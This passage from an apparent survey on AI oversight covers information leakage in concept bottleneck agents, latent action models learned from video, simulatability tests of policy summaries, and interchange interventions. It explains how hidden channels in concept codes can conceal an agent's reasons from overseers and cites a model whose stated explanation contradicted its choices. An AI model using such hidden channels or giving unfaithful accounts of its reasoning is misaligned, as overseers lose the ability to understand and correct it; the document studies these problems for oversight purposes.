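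To fix this, they also minimise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input that remains in the component once the true concept is known. It should be zero. In the phone example, it is 1 bit if people are present half the time, independently of phones. To reduce it, they train the model so that the concept alone predicts the component. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the encoder's output towards 3 for yes and −3 for no, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs the remaining differences. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 are about 2.6 and 3.5 before conversion to probabilities. With that much noise, the best guess about which of the two the encoder produced would be right about 67% of the time, and the pull towards 3 would bring this closer to chance, which is 50%.

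A cruder solution is to round every score to yes or no before the policy sees it, which restores the 10-bit limit. Information can still leak, because the errors may follow a pattern. If each of ten estimates is wrong 5% of the time, the errors can carry up to 0.29 bits per concept about something else, or 2.9 bits in total. Telling the policy whether somebody is in the room takes at most one bit.

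Leakage also makes it unclear what it means to correct a concept. To change "phone" from no to yes, someone must choose a score that stands for yes. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the common practice is to use the 95th percentile of the scores seen in the data. In the leaky robot, that score would also contain information about whether a person was there.

### The case for letting some information leak

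Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that most lists of concepts are incomplete. If the list has no label for "scales", for example, a model that identifies reptiles probably can't be accurate while using only the listed concepts. Formally, a list is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) is clearly above zero, meaning that the input X contains information about the answer Y that the true concepts C do not.

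The paper distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation of one concept carries more information about a second concept than the true value of the first does. Task leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. Researchers can only estimate these amounts of information, since representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions.

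On this view, some leakage is benign. Suppose the representation Ĉᵢ of concept i splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which someone changes when correcting the concept, and a residual Rᵢ. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals R contain whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. Given the rest of the code, the part that somebody can correct is as informative about the answer as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

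To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong answers the model gives when every concept is set to its true value. One test used bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model trained this way, with 500 extra unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck, identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model built to avoid leakage. The two estimated the concepts almost equally well. Correcting concepts raised the leaky model's accuracy further, and its average accuracy across different numbers of corrections was well above the other model's.

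Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five bottleneck entries with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. This is limited evidence that the models reason similarly, because five hundred small weights, which the comparison leaves out, can together outweigh five large ones.

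These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. The reply is less convincing on whether the named concepts account for the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and sees little reason to prefer one. But a model without leakage computes its prediction only from the listed concepts, so the list includes everything the final step used, although the model is wrong more often. Someone supervising an agent might accept worse performance in return, at least where a hidden reason could do serious harm.

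Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee that corrections work, because that also depends on how the model uses the code. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

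Correcting an agent's estimates can make it act wrongly. Suppose half of all desks have a phone, and a robot's "phone" estimate is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a phone is there. An unlabelled number in the code is 1 exactly when the estimate is wrong. The policy learns to reverse the estimate whenever that number is 1, so it always acts correctly, and both conditions for benign leakage hold. If an overseer then corrects the wrong estimates, the unlabelled number is still 1 in those cases, so the policy reverses the corrected values and the robot is wrong 5% of the time.

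Verghese and colleagues also found that training with all concepts corrected did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some concepts, as busy people are likely to do. Adding a penalty for any correction that made the answer worse greatly reduced the harm.

### Wrong concepts without leakage

A code can also mislead because its concepts are wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that add a concept layer to an image classifier after training. They call the layer faithful if its estimates match the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model is meant for. This is narrower than faithfulness to an agent's reasons, since a score could match the concept "phone" perfectly without affecting what the agent does.

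They report that unfaithful concepts and leakage can each occur without the other. A "phone" estimate that is always inverted carries information only about phones, so nothing leaks, but anyone who trusts its name will be wrong every time. The robot with scores of 0.93 and 0.97 has a correct concept but also a leak.

Good performance on the task hides both problems. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on synthetic images of coloured, patterned shapes, using labels from an automatic object detector. A classifier trained on the layer's estimates identified all 36 kinds of object almost perfectly. When they instead applied the correct rule for combining shape, colour and texture to the same estimates, accuracy was 4%, compared with the 3% expected from guessing. The classifier may have done better partly because it could adjust for shifted scores, which a fixed rule can't. But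 they also showed that, on real photographs, layers of random, meaningless "concepts" could perform about as well as layers of the same size with named concepts. Grupen's equal rewards alone are therefore poor evidence that his agents relied on the concepts as named.

### Replacing the agents' estimates with the truth

Grupen tested for leakage directly in Clean Up, a game where agents gather apples that grow only if some of them spend time cleaning a river. At every step, he replaced all the agents' concept estimates with the true values, over 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. If the agents had been using the estimates to pass along other information, the replacement would have removed that information, and reward should have dropped sharply. Reward fell only very slightly, and Grupen concluded that some leakage may exist but that the agents were mostly encoding the real concepts.

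The result does show that the second part of the network can play Clean Up nearly as well from true concepts as from its usual inputs, which rules out a policy that depends on a hidden signal for most of its reward. A comparison in the simplest layout of a cooking game also supports this. Grupen blocked the reward from influencing how agents learned their concepts, which removes the incentive to hide useful information in them. These agents did about as well as agents trained without the block.

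Replacing the predicted concept scores with true values removes leaked information but also corrects prediction errors, so a small net change in reward can hide a larger leak. If correcting the errors raised the reward by 8 points and losing the leaked information lowered it by 10, the test would show a fall of 2. The reward may also fall without any leakage, because a policy that has always received scores like 0.93 may respond oddly to an exact 1, even if the difference carried no information.

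Reward is also a coarse measure for this purpose. If the reward counts tidy desks, a robot that hides phones only when nobody is in the room might collect the same reward with or without the leak. To detect the difference, an evaluator would have to compare the robot's actions in the same situations with the estimated and the true concepts, and look separately at the moments when somebody is in the room.

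## Learning action codes from recordings of behaviour

Someone who has only a video of the cleaning robot can't read its hidden states or retrain it with a bottleneck. They don't have its actions either, because a video shows the arm moving but not the motor commands that moved it. Latent action models try to make up for the missing actions by learning a code for what happened between each frame and the next. The papers discussed here aim to train robots from video, which is plentiful but rarely includes motor commands. An overseer who infers an agent's choices from a recording faces the same problem, though the papers were not written with oversight in mind.

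### Two networks and a small code

A latent action model consists of two networks. The inverse dynamics model takes a frame o and the next frame o′ and produces a code z. The forward dynamics model takes the first frame and the code and predicts the next frame:

z = ψ_IDM(o, o′), ô′ = ψ_FDM(o, z).

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared error of the prediction,

L = E‖ô′ − o′‖².

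The first network receives o′, the frame that the second has to predict. If the code were as large as a frame, the first network could copy o′ into it, and the loss would be zero without either network learning anything about actions. The code therefore has to be small, either a short vector or an entry from a codebook. The second network already has the first frame, so the best use of a small code is to describe what changed. If the room is still and the robot's arm can move in four directions, two bits are enough to describe nearly every change, and the code will probably represent the direction of movement.

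Researchers usually label all their video with codes and train a policy to imitate the codes. Training doesn't determine which code means "left", so they then use a few recordings that include the real actions to fit a small decoder that turns codes into motor commands. LAPO, a model by Schmidt and Jiang that many later models build on, works this way.

### Why the largest change wins

A distractor is anything that changes in the recording without the agent causing it, such as a television, a passer-by or a shaking camera. The loss includes every pixel, and a person crossing the room changes far more pixels than a gripper closing on a wrapper.

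Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, proved what follows from this when both networks are linear. They write the next frame as o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the change that the agent's action causes and ε is every other change. If q + ε is uncorrelated with the first frame, the loss becomes

L = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²,

where D is the matrix that turns the new frame into a code, B turns the code back into a predicted change, and I is the identity matrix. This is the loss of principal component analysis applied to the differences between frames. A code of k numbers keeps the k directions in which frames change most, and the remaining loss is the total variance of the directions it drops. Because q and ε enter only as a sum, it makes no difference who caused a change.

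Suppose a robot arm's movements change the image along one direction with a variance of 1, and people walking past change it along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 4. A one-number code that describes the arm leaves a loss of 4, while one that describes the people leaves a loss of 1, so training will produce a code for the people. A two-number code can describe both, but then it isn't a code for the robot's action alone.

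Zhang and colleagues' simulations followed this pattern. The code captured the agent's actions first when the effects of other agents had half the standard deviation of the agent's own. When those effects had twice the standard deviation, the code captured them first, and codes of every size included them. Independent noise in every part of the image did little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change how the directions rank by variance.

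The assumption that changes are uncorrelated with the first frame fails for any agent that reacts to what it sees. The second network can then predict the agent's habitual behaviour from the first frame, and the code may keep only the rest. If the robot always bins a wrapper as soon as it sees one, its codes might contain little information about this habit. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on more random behaviour. That is sensible for teaching a robot, but an overseer can't choose how the agent behaves and would particularly want to know about its habits.

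Linear networks are much simpler than the ones people use. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the linear proof and then tested a nonlinear model on recordings of real robots. In altered copies of the recordings, a simulated robot with a different body made the same movements. They computed a code from an original first frame and an altered second frame, then gave the forward network this code and the original first frame. A code for the movement alone would have produced a picture of the original robot, but the prediction looked like the altered frame. Its match to the original second frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in ordinary use, or roughly five times the squared error. Its match to the altered second frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model worked entirely on altered video, or about one and a half times the squared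 error.

So the code could carry the appearance of the next frame as well as the movement. The test is somewhat unfair, because the robot's body really does change between the two frames, and training would contain few such pairs. The result is better evidence of what the code can transmit than of what it usually transmits.

### Background video, colour change and camera shake

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much distractors harm latent action learning in four simulated tasks, in which a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a hopper and a humanoid had to move. They recorded 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps for each task. The distractors were 60 background videos, changes in the agent's colour and a shaking camera. These were weak enough that a policy trained on the true actions still recovered most of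 the expert's performance.

They scored the codes with a linear probe, which predicts the true action from the code as

â = Mz + b.

The researchers choose M and b to minimise the squared error, without letting this fit influence the latent action model. Dividing the error by the variance of the actions gives a score of 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for doing no better than always predicting the average action. The probe needs the true actions, which were available here because the runs came from a simulator.

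A low probe error means a simple formula can recover the action from the code. As with leaky concept scores, the code may also carry other information, even a complete copy of the television picture.

LAPO's codes were poor on video with distractors. Replacing the codebook with continuous codes helped a lot on clean video but hardly at all with distractors. Nikulin and colleagues then made four changes: they compared frames up to ten steps apart, enlarged the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers, predicted a learned representation instead of pixels, and randomly shifted and distorted the images. Together these changes improved the probe score about eightfold, but task performance at most doubled. Their explanation is that the larger code contained the action along with much of the other movement, so the policy wasted capacity imitating irrelevant changes and could pick up false associations.

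True-action labels made a much bigger difference. While learning the codes, the model also had to predict the true action from the code for about 2.5% of the data (128 of the 5,000 runs). This improved task performance about fourfold on average and brought it to 0.44 times the performance of a policy trained on all the true actions. The unsupervised versions used the same labels only for the final decoder, so the gain came from using them earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough.

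The labels also made smaller codes workable. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced the supervised model's performance by 16%, compared with 63% for the unsupervised model. But Nikulin and colleagues could still reconstruct the background videos from the supervised model's internal representation of a frame, so the model had not filtered them out.

### Changing what the model has to predict

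Two papers from 2026 leave out the action labels during code learning and change the prediction target instead.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, count only errors on the agent's own pixels. Somebody draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general model for outlining objects in video, follows it from there. This gives a mask M that is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, and the loss becomes

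L = ‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / ‖M‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and ‖M‖₁ is the number of pixels the agent covers. Both networks still see the whole frame, but describing the background no longer lowers the loss.

They tested this on the four moving bodies and on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table gives their results with distractors. Return and success are shown as fractions of the return and success of the expert that produced the recordings.

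| Training of the codes | Probe error, moving bodies | Return, moving bodies | Probe error, robot arm | Success, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (LAPO) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Loss masked with SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| True-action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

On the moving bodies, masking and labels gave almost the same probe error but quite different returns, so probe error only partly predicts how well the codes work even for their intended use. Masking didn't need exact masks. With masks shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels, it still had lower probe error on the robot-arm tasks than the other methods without labels. However, the background videos in these tests played behind the agent, which suits a method that assumes the agent and the distractors occupy different pixels.

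A mask can't remove distractors that fall on the agent itself, such as changing light or reflections on a metal arm, as Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*. They first checked that the prediction target was to blame for the harm distractors cause. They rendered every frame of the ten robot-arm tasks with and without a background video, gave the model the frames with the video as input, and had it predict the next frame without the video. Probe error and task success returned to about the levels reached without distractors.

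Clean copies don't exist outside a simulator, so they used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to make a substitute. They gave it each frame with a written prompt and averaged the numbers in one of its layers into a single vector. The latent action model then had to predict the vector for the next frame instead of its pixels. In the prompt that worked best, they told the vision-language model not to describe the background and to focus on the robot arm and the object involved in the task.

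Without a remedy, the trained policies almost always failed. With vectors from the vision-language model Molmo, the success rate rose up to sixfold, and the probe error came close to its level on clean video. Newer vision-language models were not always better than older ones, and CLIP and DINOv2, two image models that take no prompt, gave the worst codes in the comparison. The method learns the codes without action labels, but the researchers chose the model and prompt by probe error, which depends on true actions, so someone with no labels would have had to guess which model and prompt to use.

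Latent action models don't always fail this badly with distractors. The near-zero success and the 0.64 in the table both come from the same ten tasks without a remedy, and the number of labels and the camera position probably explain much of the difference. In the 2026 experiments, Nikulin and colleagues moved the camera back to show more of the background video, and fitted the decoder with at most 16 labelled runs per task. Fechner and colleagues found that, on the robot-arm tasks, models without a mask needed nearly a hundred times as many labels to match the masked one.

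### Inferring an agent's choices from video

An overseer who has a log of the agent's actions should use it. Latent action models are useful when there is only a recording, for example of a robot that another company operates. A code learned from such a recording and named "moves to the next desk" may stand for a person walking past. If the office is busy whenever the robot changes desks, the name will fit nearly every example but fail when the robot works alone at night.

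Even a perfect code would recover only the action. It could show that the robot dropped a phone in the bin, but not whether it did so because of the phone's weight. As with the k-means labels, the robot does not use the code to make its decisions.

The remedies also build the overseer's expectations into the code. A mask limits the training signal to the agent's body, so an action with no visible effect on the body, such as sending a message, may get no code of its own. A prompt that directs attention to the arm and the wrapper may filter out what the robot does to a phone nearby. Such filtering helps when training a robot to pick up wrappers, but an overseer is often looking for behaviour that nobody thought to mention in the prompt. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) instead describes each change with several codes, each linked to effects in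 particular parts of the image. This might let a reader see which codes concern the background without deciding in advance what matters.

In 2025, Nikulin and colleagues wrote that there was no way to assess latent actions without action labels. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) has since proposed some checks that work without motor commands. One gives the model the same frame twice, which should produce a code close to zero. In DreamDojo, an existing model, the resulting code was 53% as long as a typical one. Another check shifts the whole picture by three pixels, as a slight camera movement would, and DreamDojo's code was then about 55% of the typical length. The paper's own model reduced these figures to 4% for identical frames and between 11% and 16% for shifted frames. A further check needs labels for the kind of movement. DreamDojo's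 codes for different movements in the same episode were more alike (a cosine similarity of 0.28) than its codes for the same movement in different episodes (0.13), so the setting influenced the code more than the movement did.

A code can pass these checks and still change with the movement of people in the background. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) reports that this mixing of the agent's actions with background movement can persist even when training includes extra guidance. An overseer with access to the room could test for it by filming the robot while it is switched off and people walk past. Any variation in the code during that recording comes from something other than the robot's choices.

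## Testing a summary by predicting what the agent does

An overseer with a log of the robot's actions can test a summary without looking inside the robot. Somebody reads the summary and a description of a situation, predicts what the robot did there, and checks the log. The reader can also be a language model or a formula. If aᵢ is the agent's action in situation i and âᵢ is the prediction, behavioural fidelity over n situations is

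F = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ],

where 1[âᵢ = aᵢ] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually call this property simulatability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it shifts the focus from faithfulness to a model's internal workings towards usefulness for prediction.

The test situations should come from episodes that weren't used to produce the summary. Otherwise, a list of everything the robot did on Tuesday would get a perfect score when tested on Tuesday's episodes, even though it wouldn't help the overseer predict what the robot does on other days. Some situations should also differ from those in the log, such as another floor of the building or the night after an office party, because the overseer will probably rely on the summary there too.

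### Comparing with a reader who has no summary

If the robot throws away 95 of every 100 objects, someone who always predicts "bin" will be right 95% of the time without reading anything. The same reader should therefore make predictions both with and without the summary. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

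NSG = (F_with − F_without) / (1 − F_without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is 0.5. A summary that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

This measure was developed for language models that explain their own answers. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its judgement. Another model was shown that answer and predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain from seeing the explanation was between 0.11 and 0.37. But roughly 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women changed places,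 it chose to swerve into the men.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it with both people and language models as readers. The phase without the explanation is especially important when the reader is a language model, because the model can predict well without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns.

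A good explanation can produce a low gain when the agent is already easy to predict without it. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a language model to behave according to its own stated rules raised the accuracy of predictions made without those rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model had become more predictable in general, which left less for the explanation to add. The accuracies with and without the explanation are therefore worth reporting along with the gain.

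### A detour with two possible reasons

In an invented example, a cleaning robot sometimes detours around the main corridor on its way to the kitchen. According to its summary, it does this when somebody is in the corridor (factor A). In fact, it does this when the corridor lights are on (factor B). A motion sensor controls the lights, so A and B agree in 95% of the logged cases.

| Situation | Cases in the log | Cases in a balanced set | Prediction from the summary | Robot's route |
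|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody there, lights on | 300 | 250 | Detour | Detour |
| Somebody there, lights off | 20 | 250 | Detour | Corridor |
| Nobody there, lights on | 30 | 250 | Corridor | Detour |
| Nobody there, lights off | 650 | 250 | Corridor | Corridor |

On the log, 950 of the 1,000 predictions are right. Someone who always predicted "corridor" would be right 670 times, so the normalised gain is (0.95 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.85, which looks excellent. Fresh recordings from the same building would give about the same result, because the motion sensor would still link the lights to people.

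In the balanced set, A and B are independent. Only 500 predictions are right, as many as someone would get by always predicting "corridor", so the gain is zero.

The most direct test is to change one factor in a single situation. The robot changes its route whenever somebody switches the lights and nothing else changes, but never when a person enters or leaves while the lights stay as they are. A few dozen such trials would settle what 1,000 logged cases left unclear, and they require only the robot's inputs and actions.

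Mayne and colleagues have reservations about tests like this because changing one feature at a time can miss how features work together, and artificial changes can produce nonsensical cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. They instead used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. This keeps the test realistic, but it also preserves the correlations in the data. For example, only 50 of the robot's 1,000 logged cases separate people from lights. An overseer has reason to use both kinds of case, since realistic ones are better for estimating how often a summary will be wrong in ordinary use, while artificial ones are often necessary for finding out which factor the agent responds to.

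### Rare decisions with high costs

An average can also hide errors in the few decisions that matter most. Suppose the robot handles 10,000 objects, 20 of them phones. A summary that gives the wrong prediction for every phone and the right one for everything else scores 99.8%. The overseer should therefore score the phones separately and report how many were tested. Even 20 correct predictions out of 20 would be weak evidence, because a summary that is wrong about 14% of phones would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. To get stronger evidence, the overseer may have to put more phones on desks.

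Someone also has to judge which decisions have serious consequences. If the agent estimates the value of its actions, one way to do this is to use those estimates.

### Summaries made of selected episodes

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used such estimates to select short clips of an agent's behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst action:

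I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

If a robot holding a phone expects 10 points for setting it aside and −40 for throwing it away, the importance is 50. If it expects 8 points from one route to the kitchen and 7 from another, the importance is 1.

They tested the method on agents playing Mrs. Pacman, a maze game in which the player collects pellets and avoids ghosts. The algorithm processed 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. The five clips can end up showing nearly the same scene, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already selected and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. This way, a less important scene can stay in the summary if it is different enough.

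Participants watched summaries of agents of differing skill and chose which agent would play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play, and the diverse variant improved their choices further. This is evidence that the summaries help people judge skill, but someone can recognise a good player without knowing what it responds to.

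Amir and Amir acknowledge that the importance score is sensitive to the number of available actions. One terrible option is enough to make a state look important. At the top of a staircase, a robot might expect 8 points from either of two safe routes and −50 from driving down the stairs. The importance is 58, even though the choice between the safe routes makes no difference. Some later studies subtract the second-highest value instead of the lowest, which gives zero here. The score also depends on the agent's own estimates of value. If a robot has never learned that phones are valuable, it may expect the same reward for keeping them as for binning them, and the algorithm would leave out the moments the robot's owner most needs to see. An overseer should therefore pick some of the high-stakes cases without consulting the agent's estimates.

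Clips selected separately for two agents can also make them look more alike than they are. Amitai and Amir (2022) explain in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents may rate the same moments as important and act identically in them, but differ in many other places. Their algorithm runs one agent and checks at each step what the other would do. Where the two disagree, π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s), it lets the other agent continue for a few steps. It then ranks the disagreements by the difference in the two agents' combined valuation of the states where the two paths end. In a study using the game Frogger, participants were better at identifying the superior agent with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. A similar search could compare an agent with a surrogate and find surrogate failures that random test cases might miss.

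Readers have to guess an agent's priorities from clips. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that estimate each kind of reward separately and choose actions by the total, Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a). Their driving agent had separate estimates for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants who saw these estimates as bars were better at identifying the agents' priorities, and the bars helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did. HIGHLIGHTS added some benefit when two priorities were close together. The bars have a stronger claim than clips to reflect the agent's reasons, because the agent adds up these numbers to choose an action. But they work only for agents built this way, and they show which rewards the agent expects without showing which features of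 the scene produced those estimates.

### Turning episodes into text

A written summary can describe patterns that a viewer would otherwise have to find in the clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a rule-based program to describe in words what an agent saw and did at each step. They gave the descriptions from 50 episodes to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it to summarise the agent's policy. Because the answers varied, they generated ten summaries for each agent and kept the one whose embedding was fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between summaries that were too general and too specific.

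The agents moved around small grids, unlocking doors or avoiding lava. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of them and wrote their own summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. They all rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which Admoni and colleagues call a possible hallucination. A video of the agent's moves could hardly confirm this claim, because the checking would happen inside the network.

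The user study recruited 200 people, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. Participants watched an agent and then compared a text summary with a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. They then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video summaries on any of the three questions, though people given the text were significantly more confident on the question about an agent that could see only nearby squares.

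Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. GPT-4 Turbo received only descriptions of observations and actions, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour. Such a guess can be right. For example, the summary of the short-sighted agent described its decisions as heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision, which matches how the researchers built the agent. They had written the descriptions from the agent's point of view, which probably made the pattern easier to detect.

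### The reader affects the score

A summary that shows an agent's actions in a few situations leaves the reader to work out the rest. One reader may look for the most similar example and predict the same action. Another may infer what the agent wants and then plan how to get it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries for each kind of reader by choosing a set T of k examples to maximise

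ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where M is a model of the reader, π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a reader would reconstruct from the examples, π* is the agent's actual policy, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

Simulated readers usually did much worse with a summary meant for the other kind of reader. Lage and colleagues later showed some of the summaries to people in a navigation task. For those summaries, simulated accuracy was 63% and 91% when the summary suited the reader, and 20% and 24% when it did not. They also measured how much reward each reconstructed policy would lose, which accuracy alone does not show. In a simulation of HIV treatment, one mismatched reader predicted few actions correctly but lost little reward, so many of its errors were presumably about choices that mattered little.

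Then 147 people each studied one summary and predicted nine actions that it didn't show. In the HIV task, 78% described a method based on finding similar examples. Those whose summary suited this method got 45% right, compared with 33% for the others and 25% for random guessing. In the navigation task, the two summaries made no difference (38% and 37%, with 20% expected from guessing), but how people read them seemed to matter. The 20 who described inferring the agent's goal got 66% right, while the 11 who described copying examples got 27%. These groups are small, and because participants chose their own methods, those who inferred the goal may have been better at the task anyway.

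A fidelity score therefore depends on who does the predicting. Using the same summary, the simulated reader got 67% of the nine HIV test cases right, while people got 45%. People did not extract all the information available in the summary. A test that uses a formula as the reader could make a summary look more useful than it would be to a human supervisor.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of agents that each see only their own surroundings. Their summaries are diagrams that show which tasks came before others and which agents did them. They define a summary as correct if every task order it shows matches what the agents did, and as complete if it includes each agent's full sequence of tasks. They prove that their summaries meet both conditions for the episode summarised.

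Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate flowchart for each agent. Yet they rated the summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. In Admoni and colleagues' study, people clearly preferred the text but did not identify agents significantly better with it. These results give little reason to measure people's preferences instead of testing their predictions.

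In a second study by Boggess and colleagues, 21 people used explanations that answered questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. Participants made significantly more correct predictions on all three types of question than with a baseline that treated each agent separately, and they rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities. Both studies had small samples recruited through university mailing lists, although the improvements in the second were very large.

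The "when" explanations look like reasons, such as that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C. But the method gets this "must" by finding the shortest logical rule that separates recorded cases where the agents did the task from cases where they did not. If somebody had been in the corridor on every recorded detour, the method could produce the rule that somebody must be there for the robot to detour.

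### What a matching surrogate leaves open

A surrogate makes predictions automatically, and people can study its structure to understand the agent. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds surrogates as graphs. Experts first choose features that people can understand, such as the number of soldiers on each side of a strategy game. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how a change in one affects the other while adjusting for the rest. The method draws an arrow if nearly all the estimates point in the same direction. To predict an action, it combines the features with arrows leading to that action, giving more weight to stronger arrows.

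They recorded 200 episodes of trained agents and compared the graph's predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree. The table gives the percentage of actions each predicted correctly.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel (a two-player ball game) | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
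| MicroRTS-Lite (a small strategy game) | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

The graph did best in every task except CartPole. The test included only cases where the action depended on other features in the graph, so these percentages don't cover everything the agents did.

In an exploratory study with eight experienced strategy-game players, participants answered 8 of 8 questions about what would happen next correctly when they had the graph, and 4 of 8 when they did not. Those without the graph could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, while those with it could not look back. Zhang and colleagues note that the numbers are too small for a statistical comparison.

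Zhang and colleagues state that their causal graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour over the recorded trajectories, "rather than to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". The arrows come from those recordings and rest on the assumption that the chosen features include everything relevant. A good match doesn't show that the agent works like the graph, since in CartPole an ordinary decision tree predicted more of the agent's actions than the graph did.

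Better scores would not remove this problem. Two robots might both take the detour whenever the corridor lights are on, one to avoid glare from the polished floor and the other because it treats the lights as a sign that people are around. As long as every corridor has a polished floor, the two behave identically, and a summary that describes either robot as avoiding lit corridors gets a perfect score, even on a test set that balances lights and people. If the building's owner lays carpet, the robot that avoids glare will stop taking the detour. A tester could discover this beforehand by trying a carpeted corridor, but would first have to suspect that the floor matters. Changing the robot's internal states is one way to find out which other conditions to test.

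## Testing a summary by intervening on the agent

A tester who sets a factor by hand breaks its usual links with other factors, such as the motion sensor's link between people and lights in the robot's corridor. In statistical notation, P(a | x) is the probability of action a when x happens to be present, and P(a | do(x)) is its probability when somebody makes x present. The robot took the detour in 300 of the 320 logged cases with a person, so P(detour | person) is about 94%. If a person walks in while the tester keeps the lights off, the probability of a detour drops to zero.

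The same applies to the robot's internal states. A probe might recover "somebody is in the corridor" from one layer with perfect accuracy, but later layers might not use that information. To find out whether they do, a tester has to change the layer and see whether the action changes.

### Swapping part of an internal state

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal state on one input with the state that part had on another input. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a six-step test of explanations on this operation. They credit the operation to a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts.

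1. Write the explanation as a small causal model C with an intermediate variable V.
2. Choose a location L in the network N that might hold the value of V.
3. Run the network on a source input s and save its state at L.
4. Run it on a base input b, overwrite L with the saved state, and let the later layers finish.
5. Work out what C would output for b if V had the value it takes on s.
6. Compare the two outputs.

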